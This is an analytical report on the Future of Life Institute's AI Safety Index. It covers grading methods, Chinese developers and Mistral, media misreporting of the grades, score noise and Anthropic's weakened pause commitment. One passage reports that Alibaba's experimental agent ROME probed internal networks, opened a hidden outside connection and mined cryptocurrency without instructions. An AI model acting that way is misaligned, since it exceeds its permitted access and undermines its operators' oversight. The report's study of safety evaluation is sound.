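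Common Sense Media uses eight principles about what AI should do, the first of which is to put people first. It says they represent its values and serve as the rubric for its assessments. A review can rate the risk of the product and of individual principles separately, with levels that include minimal, low, high and unacceptable. According to the California School Boards Association's report *Risk assessment finds AI chatbots aren't good for addressing teens' mental health*, "unacceptable" in one assessment meant that harm was too likely and its consequences too serious.

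Evaluators also consider the product around the model, including parental controls, which a refusal test would not measure. In its review of OpenAI's video app Sora, Common Sense Media objected that parents could turn off a few features, such as direct messages, but could not see what their children were making or receive alerts about worrying material.

In August 2024, Common Sense Media rated Anthropic's Claude a minimal risk, Google's Gemini a low risk and the search chatbot Perplexity a high risk (*New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks*, 2024). Its reviews warned that live web search could lead young users to mistake a chatbot's answers for facts.

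The second result is much harsher. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that social AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, pose an unacceptable risk to anyone under 18. The group worked with specialists from Stanford's medical school to test products including Nomi, Replika and Character.AI. The Index does not grade Character.AI, which Sewell Setzer's mother sued.

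These ratings go out of date quickly and depend on which version of a product was tested. *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens* reported that Common Sense Media later rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini a high risk. Common Sense Media did find, however, that both versions clearly told children they were talking to a computer, not a friend. Gemini had not necessarily become more dangerous since 2024, because the later assessment covered versions that Google offered specifically to young people, but a parent relying on the "low" rating from 2024 would be misled.

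Catastrophic risk has almost no bearing on these ratings. A chatbot could be gentle with teenagers and still help a trained biologist make a weapon, and its developer could have no plan for what to do if it lost control of a more powerful successor. The ratings also assess individual products rather than companies. For example, Common Sense Media lists Meta AI separately from Instagram's recommended content and gives Meta no combined grade.

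## The grades of Chinese companies and Mistral

An outside rater cannot score safety tests that a company does not disclose, so a low grade may mean that the company takes few precautions, or that it takes some and publishes little about them. This ambiguity matters most for the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which together held four of the bottom five places in the Summer 2026 edition of the Index.

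Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All four got an F for both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. On Current Harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, which was better than Meta's D-. DeepSeek also got a D-, and Mistral got an F.

The next table lists some of what the Future of Life Institute found on catastrophic risk.

| Evidence | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
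|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests for dangerous abilities | None | None | None | None |
| Outside testing before release | Told the institute it commissioned none | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Own safety framework | Promised, not published | Not published | Not published | Promised, not published |
| Papers on extreme risks since 2023 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No | No |

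Most of these entries record only that the institute found no evidence of a practice. Z.ai's lack of outside testing is the clearest case of a missing practice, because the company itself reported it.

### Chinese law on present harms

China's national rules require AI providers to file their algorithms with regulators, assess a service's security before release and label AI-generated content. They also specify what a model must refuse to do. According to the Future of Life Institute, penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores. Users can sue, and some offences carry prison sentences.

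A national standard sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is officially a recommendation, but companies have to follow it in practice because regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Another standard, from 2025, requires visible labels on content that could mislead people, and requires every generated file to contain metadata identifying the provider.

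These rules probably raised the Chinese companies' grades for Current Harms. The institute recorded a "Yes" for all three on watermarking, citing the labelling standard and the government's action against companies that break it. It cited no check of the companies' own output. If all nine indicators in the domain have equal weight, full marks for watermarking add 4.0 / 9 = 0.44 points to the domain score. Without those points, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would have received a D or a D+ instead of a C-.

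However, a legal duty is weak evidence of what a company does. Chinese rules forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, yet a government cybersecurity centre publicly named Z.ai's chatbot Qingyan for collecting more than its users had authorised. DeepSeek is subject to the same national laws, but it left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. The security company Wiz found the database and got no reply from DeepSeek, although someone locked it within about half an hour.

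Missing evidence can also raise a company's grade in this domain. Much of the evidence against OpenAI and Meta came from lawsuits and court filings. The institute lists no such suits against the Chinese companies. This may mean that their products did less harm, or that fewer victims sued and fewer journalists investigated.

### No binding national rules on catastrophic risk

No binding national rule in China explicitly covers catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The city of Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI but does not specify which risks to assess, and its rules do not apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in Zhejiang province. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its detailed requirements cover only AI assistance with cyberattacks.

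The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 calls for preventing a loss of control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival, and recommends regular testing for it. But the document is guidance and carries no penalties. China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI, describes the article as mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for developers.

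Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The academy gives loss of control a "medium-low priority" because, although it would be very severe, it is unlikely soon. The academy also finds that Chinese safety tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks.

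A company that did what Chinese law requires and published little else would therefore get roughly the grades that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got. The Future of Life Institute similarly writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", which would mean that they got some of their points because of the law.

American companies' grades may partly reflect law too. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the institute notes that the leading companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But law cannot explain the whole American lead, because Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before any of these laws existed.

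### How the Index treats missing evidence

In the Summer 2025 edition, Z.ai and DeepSeek both received failing grades. The institute cautioned that the Index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, but it did not adjust the grades. It added that Chinese companies rely less on self-governance because the state already regulates them.

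Since Winter 2025 the institute has included a summary of Chinese law in each grading sheet, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies by American and European expectations. It takes no position on whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft rules, which are common in China. Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose to a D when the summaries first appeared, but Z.ai has since dropped to a D- and DeepSeek to an F. The panel and some of the evidence changed over the same period, so it is unclear from the grades how much the summaries helped.

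Reviewers still disagree about how to interpret the lack of reports about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers on AI safety, so the lack of reported retaliation at DeepSeek and Z.ai is weak evidence that staff can speak freely. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for Governance and Accountability. Alibaba Cloud got a higher grade, a D-, even though reviewers cited documented retaliation against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case.

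Two indicators in Information Sharing fit Chinese companies badly. One is whether a company has reported to the G7's voluntary AI scheme, and the institute notes beside their entries that the Chinese companies are not based in G7 countries. The other is whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice. With equal weights, full marks instead of zero on both would add 8.0 / 60, or 0.13, to a company's overall score. That would be just enough to raise Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, but DeepSeek would still fail.

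In Risk Assessment, companies could have more good practices that they haven't disclosed. But if Z.ai could document testing as thorough as Google DeepMind's and earned a C+ in that domain, its overall score would rise only from 0.88 to between 1.15 and 1.33, a D or at best a D+. Missing documents in one domain therefore cannot explain the whole gap between Z.ai and the leaders.

Z.ai's survey answers show that a company can have safety practices it hasn't disclosed publicly. The company said it has an unpublished strategy for existential risk and formal rules for the internal use of models that might scheme or speed up AI research. It also said it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for harmful or unexpected behaviour. None of this was in its public documents. But outsiders can't judge an unpublished strategy, and Z.ai still got an F for Existential Safety.

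The grading sheet also attributes survey answers about emergency drills and withdrawing faulty models to Alibaba Cloud, although the company did not submit a survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response the reviewers praised. If so, Alibaba Cloud may have received some credit for Z.ai's precautions.

Publishing a safety framework is itself a safety practice, so a company without a published framework lacks a practice as well as evidence. Z.ai and Mistral both signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign, but they and Z.ai joined a separate set of Chinese commitments. DeepSeek was one of seventeen companies that signed these in December 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strongly similar to industry-led efforts elsewhere. Signatories agreed to assess misuse in frontier fields and to disclose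 their safety governance proactively. DeepSeek's lack of disclosure therefore falls short of a Chinese standard it accepted, which weakens the argument that the Index merely imposes foreign norms.

Thirteen Chinese companies have since also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Signing is weak evidence that a company follows through unless it also reports what it has done.

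Failure to respond to journalists is less informative. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the Winter 2025 edition, but neither did Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

### Independent evidence on Chinese models

When developers don't disclose safety information, others can test their models directly. In 2025, Concordia AI launched a platform that tests models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks.

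In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the platform's latest report, whose main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This agrees with the Index, in which Existential Safety is the weakest domain across the industry. But a trend across developers does not show that Chinese companies deserve lower grades than American ones. Tests on a finished model also cannot show whether its developer looked for dangers before release, which is much of what Risk Assessment covers.

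The Center for AI Safety's results, which the Future of Life Institute used for Current Harms, allow a more direct comparison. The three Chinese companies' models scored between 98.4 and 100 on refusing dangerous virology questions, where lower scores are better, so their safeguards seem to be weak and not just poorly documented. However, Google DeepMind's model did about as badly, and that company got a C+ for Risk Assessment. The virology results therefore don't explain why the Chinese companies rank so far behind Google DeepMind.

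The companies differ more clearly on tests of whether attackers can hijack a model working as an agent. DeepSeek's model scored 90.9 and Z.ai's 75.8, compared with 68.0 for Google DeepMind's model and 41.5 for OpenAI's. Alibaba Cloud's model had no score.

Alibaba's own researchers reported some of the most telling evidence on loss of control. During training, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without instructions. The company's firewall detected this before the research team did, which suggests the team was not monitoring the agent closely enough. But the researchers disclosed the incident in a paper, and the Index's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with handling it properly. The institute filed the incident under Current Harms, so Alibaba Cloud's openness probably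 helped its present-harm grade more than its catastrophic-risk grades.

### Why Mistral came last

A lack of relevant law cannot explain Mistral's grades, because the EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Mistral also signed the code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. Under the code, signatories should run state-of-the-art tests for catastrophic risks and, in most cases, use independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that Mistral had done either for its model Large 3. However, signatories report to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have given the regulator evidence that the public has not seen. Chinese companies' filings and security assessments may also contain such evidence.

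Mistral's F for Current Harms is the best supported of its grades, because it rests mainly on test results and more disclosure would not change the evidence behind it. Its Large 3 model had the worst score of the eight models tested on all four benchmarks. On AIR-Bench it refused only 40 per cent of the harmful requests, while the next lowest models refused 77 per cent. Mistral also publishes the model's weights without protection against people removing its safeguards, and the institute found no watermark.

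Mistral's other failing grades depend much more on missing documents. The company has published no dangerous-capability tests, safety framework, whistleblowing policy or plan for monitoring its models in internal use. Its overall grade is failing more because of these gaps than because of its benchmark results. A C- for Current Harms would have raised its overall score from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F.

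The panel also objected that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. These statements probably had little effect on Mistral's Existential Safety grade, since DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got the same F without similar criticism. They may have lowered its Information Sharing grade more. Mistral got the same D- as DeepSeek there, although Mistral had signed both the EU code and the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had signed neither.

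Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has taken a similarly hands-off position on military customers, saying that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", though he accepts responsibility for choosing whom the company works with. Defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, but the reviewers did not explicitly count this against the company.

Mistral is secretive about other subjects too. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, gave the company zero for disclosure about the web crawlers it uses to collect training data. This secrecy makes it more plausible that Mistral does some safety work it does not publish, but is not evidence that the work exists.

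Mistral did not answer the institute's survey and does not appear to have replied publicly to its grade. Outsiders therefore still do not know whether the company tested Large 3 for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, which it cannot take back from people who have downloaded them.

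## How the letter grades were reported

The headline of Kulp's (2025) Fortune article, *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, called the Winter 2025 edition an "existential safety index". The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* presented the same edition as if it had identified the AI that does the most damage. Neither headline describes what the overall grade measures, because Existential Safety and Current Harms are only two of the Index's six domains.

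### Headlines about one domain

Fortune's headline also said that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. All three got a D overall, though they got an F for Existential Safety, as did Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The article itself is more accurate. Kulp mentions risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms, lists the companies in order, and notes that few letter grades were above a C (11 of the 48 domain grades were). On present harms, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that cases such as teenage suicides had made people realise "this isn't the future we're talking about".

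Tech Brew first published the piece as *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), a headline that doesn't mention a specific domain. The narrower description probably came from Fortune, which republished the piece.

The Independent's article has the opposite mismatch. Its headline is about a ranking by harm, but almost all of the text is about catastrophic risk, with one mention of "AI psychosis". The article never says which AI is the most harmful, and the phrase quoted in the headline doesn't appear in the text. Readers would probably conclude that it is Alibaba Cloud, which the article places last overall, but xAI got the only F for Current Harms. Alibaba Cloud got a D+, the same as Meta and DeepSeek. The Independent also wrote that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, although Z.ai's 1.12 was slightly above Meta's 1.10.

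Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* specified in its headline which domain the companies had failed. Five of the eight got an F in that domain and the other three got a D. The article was less accurate about the other domains. It said OpenAI got an A or a B for governance, but the grade was a C+. It also said all three Chinese developers failed on safety frameworks, but Z.ai got a D-.

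Euronews (2025) opened with the lack of credible plans to prevent catastrophe, then turned to lawsuits over chatbots accused of acting as a "suicide coach". The Index covers both subjects, but reviewers graded them in separate domains. A reader of the article could easily take the lawsuits as evidence about the missing plans.

Axios led its coverage of the Summer 2026 edition with the finding that several companies had weakened their promises to pause development, rather than with a grade. The finding is more informative than a letter grade because readers can look up the old and new promises and compare them.

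### What counts as a pass

School grades suggest a pass mark, but journalists have disagreed about which grade it is. Tom's Guide's headline for *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* said that the other five companies "barely pass". Their grades ranged from Anthropic's C to xAI's D-, so Tom's Guide counted a D- as a pass. A year later Denver7, a Colorado television station, reported that only two companies had earned "a passing C grade", and those only barely. But three companies had reached a C, including Google DeepMind with 2.08, and Anthropic's 2.67 was well above the 2.0 required.

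All eight companies passed in Winter 2025 if a D counts as a pass, and three did if it doesn't. American schools also disagree about whether a D is a pass, so neither outlet was unreasonable, but the Index has no pass mark.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard has a written standard for each letter in each domain. In the first edition, a C for Risk Assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations. A D meant that a company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels", and an F meant that it had not seriously engaged in the work. Few people would call a D a pass, since it means that a company has done something, but not enough for anyone to know how dangerous its models are.

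The overall grade is only an average and has no written description of its own. Anthropic's C+ in Winter 2025 combined an A- for Information Sharing with a D for Existential Safety, and none of the written standards describes that combination.

The written standards are absolute, so every company can do badly. A C also suggests average performance, but in the Summer 2026 edition the top company got a C+ and the middle company of the nine, Z.ai, got a D-. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the first edition "gave mostly Ds and Fs", a summary the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its list of coverage. The summary was accurate, since 28 of the 36 domain grades were Ds or Fs.

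The Future of Life Institute deliberately chose a familiar format. Tegmark said it launched the Index "to give the public a clear picture" of where the companies stand, and the Summer 2025 report says the institute designed the presentation for both experts and non-experts. The institute aims to put pressure on companies' reputations, which works only if outsiders notice the results. Someone who has never read a safety framework still knows that a D is bad. But readers also bring their own ideas about passing and averages, and the institute does little to correct them.

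The format can also mislead people about what was graded. Most of the first edition's 42 indicators concerned company policies and conduct, but United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test* called that edition a test in its title, which suggests that somebody had examined the products. eWeek did not treat the 2026 grades as product tests, and advised business buyers to ask suppliers for current test results and incident procedures.

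### OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C

Companies with the same letter grade can have very different scores, and a small change in score can change a company's grade. An article on Magzter correctly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the highest grade in Winter 2025, a C+. Anthropic's score, however, was 0.36 points higher. In the next edition, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

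The grade table in the Summer 2026 report uses arrows to mark changes in letter grades. The next table shows those arrows beside the changes in score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 | None |
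| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 | Down |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 | Down |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 | Down |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Up |

A company gets an arrow only if its score crosses a grade cut-off. OpenAI and xAI both have downward arrows, though xAI's score fell about seventeen times as far as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far as OpenAI's, and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as far, but neither company has an arrow.

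Ranks can mislead in the same way. The Future of Life Institute lists "Meta improves and xAI deteriorates" as a key finding, based on Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Axios repeated those ranks. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI, but it had little room to fall because it was already seventh of eight.

OpenAI's total barely changed, but its grades in individual categories moved more. They fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing, and rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. In Risk Assessment, OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+ but still overtook Anthropic, which had also dropped from a B to a C+. A headline could accurately have reported either that OpenAI ranked first in testing for dangerous abilities or that its grade for this had fallen.

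The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot use the spread of those grades to calculate a margin of error and judge whether a change in a company's score is too small to mean anything. Suppose, for illustration, that seven reviewers graded every domain and their grades for a company had a standard deviation of 0.5, or half a letter. The standard error of a domain score, which is its typical error due to this disagreement, would be 0.5 / √7, or about 0.19. If disagreements in different domains were unrelated, the standard error of the average of six domains would be 0.19 / √6, or about 0.08, and that of the difference between two editions would be about 0.11.

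On those assumptions, OpenAI's change of 0.03 points would be far too small to distinguish from noise, while xAI's would be almost five times the typical error. The true spread might be wider or narrower, but it would have to be very narrow for a 0.03-point change to mean much.

xAI's fall is therefore much better evidence that something changed. It ran across several domains, with Current Harms responsible for less than a fifth of it. The other seven companies lost an average of 0.11 points over the same period, so even if the whole panel had become that much stricter, xAI would still have fallen by about 0.4.

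### Comparing the four editions

The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that it can track how each company's practices change. This fairly describes the last two editions, which share 35 indicators, but not the full series.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
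| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
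| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average, all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average, the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The last two rows show how adding companies affects the average. The six companies that appear in every edition have kept most of their gains. The average across all companies has fallen back almost to its December 2024 level, mainly because the newcomers scored badly.

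Changes in the indicators are harder to correct for. The institute scored lobbying under Transparency and Communication in the first edition, moved it to Governance and Accountability in Summer 2025, and then replaced it with a broader indicator on policy engagement in Information Sharing. If indicators within a domain have equal weight, the last move cut the subject's share of the overall score from 1/30 to 1/60, so a company that lobbied against safety laws in the same way throughout 2025 would have lost fewer points for it in the second half of the year. The institute scored military use under Governance and Accountability in the first edition, dropped it in 2025, and restored it under Current Harms in 2026.

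The treatment of the survey also changed after the first edition, in which a company that did not engage with it lost one grade step in Transparency and Communication. The Future of Life Institute appears to mean a whole point, because it describes another adjustment both as a third of a grade step and as a third of a point. OpenAI had declined to support the project, so the penalty could have lowered its overall score by as much as 1/6 of a point (0.17). OpenAI answered the next survey, and its overall score rose by 0.78. Up to about a fifth of that rise may reflect the end of the penalty.

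The review panel also changed. Only four reviewers (Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur) have served on every panel, and after Winter 2025 two people left and one joined. If all eight earlier reviewers had graded every domain, and the two who left had scored OpenAI 0.3 points higher than the others did, their departure alone would have lowered its score by 0.3 × 2/8 = 0.075, more than twice its actual fall.

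Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in both of the latest editions, which makes its grades useful to compare. Six of the eight companies still got a lower letter in Summer 2026, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all fell to an F. The lower grades could reflect a stricter new panel or a real decline in how well the companies documented their newest models.

The institute seldom mentions such doubts in its own publicity. For the Summer 2025 edition, Hardin announced in a headline that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. This was true, although Google DeepMind's own score had risen by 0.21.

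In the Winter 2025 press release, Cumming described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest. Whether the divide grew depends on how you measure it. The gap between third and fourth place widened from 0.53 to 0.91 points. But among the seven companies graded in both 2025 editions, the gap between the average scores of the top three and the other four narrowed from 1.35 to 1.25 points, because the weaker companies gained more.

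Cumming also wrote that Current Harms scores were considerably lower than in previous editions, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. Four of the seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) received a lower letter grade than in the summer. The ChatGPT incidents could explain OpenAI's lower grade but are unlikely to explain the other three. Some of the tests had also changed since the summer. OpenAI's score in the domain was slightly higher than in the first edition.

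### Mistakes in the institute's reports

Some confusion about the grades comes from the reports themselves. The results text of the Summer 2026 report mistakenly lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, while the grade table lists it as a C. A journalist who relied on the text would report that the company's grade had not changed, when it had fallen from a C+ to a C.

The same report says that "No company exceeds C-" in Existential Safety. This is literally true, but it implies that some company got a C-, when the best grade was a D+. The Future of Life Institute repeats the line in its two-page summary and on the edition's web page. The report also introduces "eight companies" and then names nine, an inconsistency that the web page corrects.

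The Future of Life Institute's web page also contains a mistake, because it explains the scale using whole letters only, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. Readers who relied on it could not work out what a C+ was worth or why OpenAI had lost that grade.

Earlier editions contain mistakes as well. The Winter 2025 report says it kept 32 of the summer edition's 34 indicators, but the Future of Life Institute had used 33 that summer. The winter edition removed two indicators and added four, for a published total of 35, so it must have started with 33 and kept 31.

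For the first edition, the Future of Life Institute had planned to give xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) a bonus of a third of a point, reasoning that companies with stronger models should meet higher standards. It dropped the bonus for simplicity and said that this had not changed the ranking. But a third of a point would have raised Zhipu AI's score from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32. The statement can be right only if the institute meant a smaller bonus or would have applied it differently.

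None of these slips alters a published score. They do make it safer to quote the grade table than the sentences around it.

### How the companies replied

The companies that responded to the Index have mostly not disputed particular grades. In December 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reported replies from three companies. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards, and tests its models rigorously. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". The other five companies did not respond.

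Google also pointed The Independent to its safety framework. The framework was relevant to an article about catastrophic risk, though the reviewers had already read it and given it a C+. It did not address the C for Current Harms.

After coming last in 2026, Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts. It argued that because anyone can download its models, businesses can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk.

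The Index does mark companies down when users can remove a model's safeguards, so the objection has some merit. But with equal weighting, that indicator makes up only 1/54 of the overall score. Full marks instead of zero would have raised Mistral's score by 4.0 / 54, or 0.07 points, from 0.33 to about 0.40, which is still an F. Releasing model weights also does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy.

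The survey has drawn more detailed answers than journalists have. For the first edition, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the institute's questions, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. xAI's answers were unusually frank. It wrote "Not E's style", presumably referring to Elon Musk, when asked whether any internal body reviewed decisions to release powerful models. A staff member called Dan answered the question on internal audits by reporting that he went to "various random meetings to see what's happening". Reviewers gave xAI an F for Governance and Accountability but a C for Transparency and Communication, the highest grade in that domain.

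Participation has since grown, and Tegmark told Kulp that the industry was taking the Index more seriously. He cited, as one example, Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy. But the number of companies that answered was five in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, with Meta replacing xAI in the later edition.

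## Anthropic: ranked first and called unsafe

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the Index, though its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.58 points in December 2024 to 0.38 in Summer 2026. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, a coalition that included two Nobel laureates and a Turing Award winner declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". One of the seven people who graded the company for the Summer 2026 edition signed the declaration.

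In that edition, Anthropic's overall C+ (2.66) combined domain grades ranging from a B+ for Information Sharing to a D+ for Existential Safety, and no company got a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. OpenAI scored higher in Risk Assessment, with 2.54 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Both companies got a C+ there, which requires a score of at least 2.3, so Anthropic was at most 0.24 points behind.

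### What reviewers praised and faulted

Reviewers praised Anthropic mostly for what it has written down, tested or disclosed. They judged its safety framework the most detailed, with defined thresholds and a named officer responsible for carrying it out. One reviewer said the company had strong tests of whether its models can scheme or do AI research on their own. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers thought its engagement with AI legislation was generally positive.

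According to the Future of Life Institute, a reviewer found that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" in Risk Assessment, although the panel credited its framework for promising third-party audits. The two judgements are compatible because Risk Assessment covers the assessments a company has carried out, while its promises are graded in a separate domain. Anthropic promises only that outsiders will check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, and it states that this review will not cover the results.

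Reviewers made their harshest comments in the Existential Safety domain. Several wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, and are risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The two companies still share the highest grade in the domain, a D+, because they have done more research on controlling AI and given more support to outside researchers than most of the other companies.

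### Military use and the Minab school strike

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. But Anthropic kept limits on using its model for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract in early 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use.

One reviewer praised the limit on surveillance, but the panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the American campaign against Iran. The strike reportedly killed around 120 children. When Bloomberg asked about it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

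Amodei may be right about the red lines, but that is a weak defence, because a system that helps to choose targets stays within Anthropic's limits however many civilians die, as long as a person approves each strike. A company that does not know how a customer used its model also cannot tell whether its safeguards worked. Bloomberg published the interview on 10 June, a week after the reviewers received their grading sheets, so the sheets could not have included Amodei's answer. The institute advised Anthropic to establish stronger safeguards for military use.

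Military use is hard to rate fairly because the important facts are often secret and the companies' positions differ widely. xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny American allegations that they support China's armed forces. The reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, an early supplier of national-security AI, so their comments do not show whether they thought a company with some limits was better or worse than one with none.

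Military use could still change the overall grade that headlines report. If all nine Current Harms indicators have equal weight, moving a company from an F to a B on military use adds 3.0 / 54, or about 0.06 points, to its overall score. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. At the time, the company wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures could not keep up. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

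The promise always had an exception. GovAI explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then press the American government to regulate.

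Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, which the old policy had promised for more dangerous models. It also now promises to delay only in certain situations, and only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

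| Situation | Policy from October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
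| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a race against a careless competitor, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The old promise was already weak in that situation, so the phrase "dropped its pause commitment" overstates the change. The larger change is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

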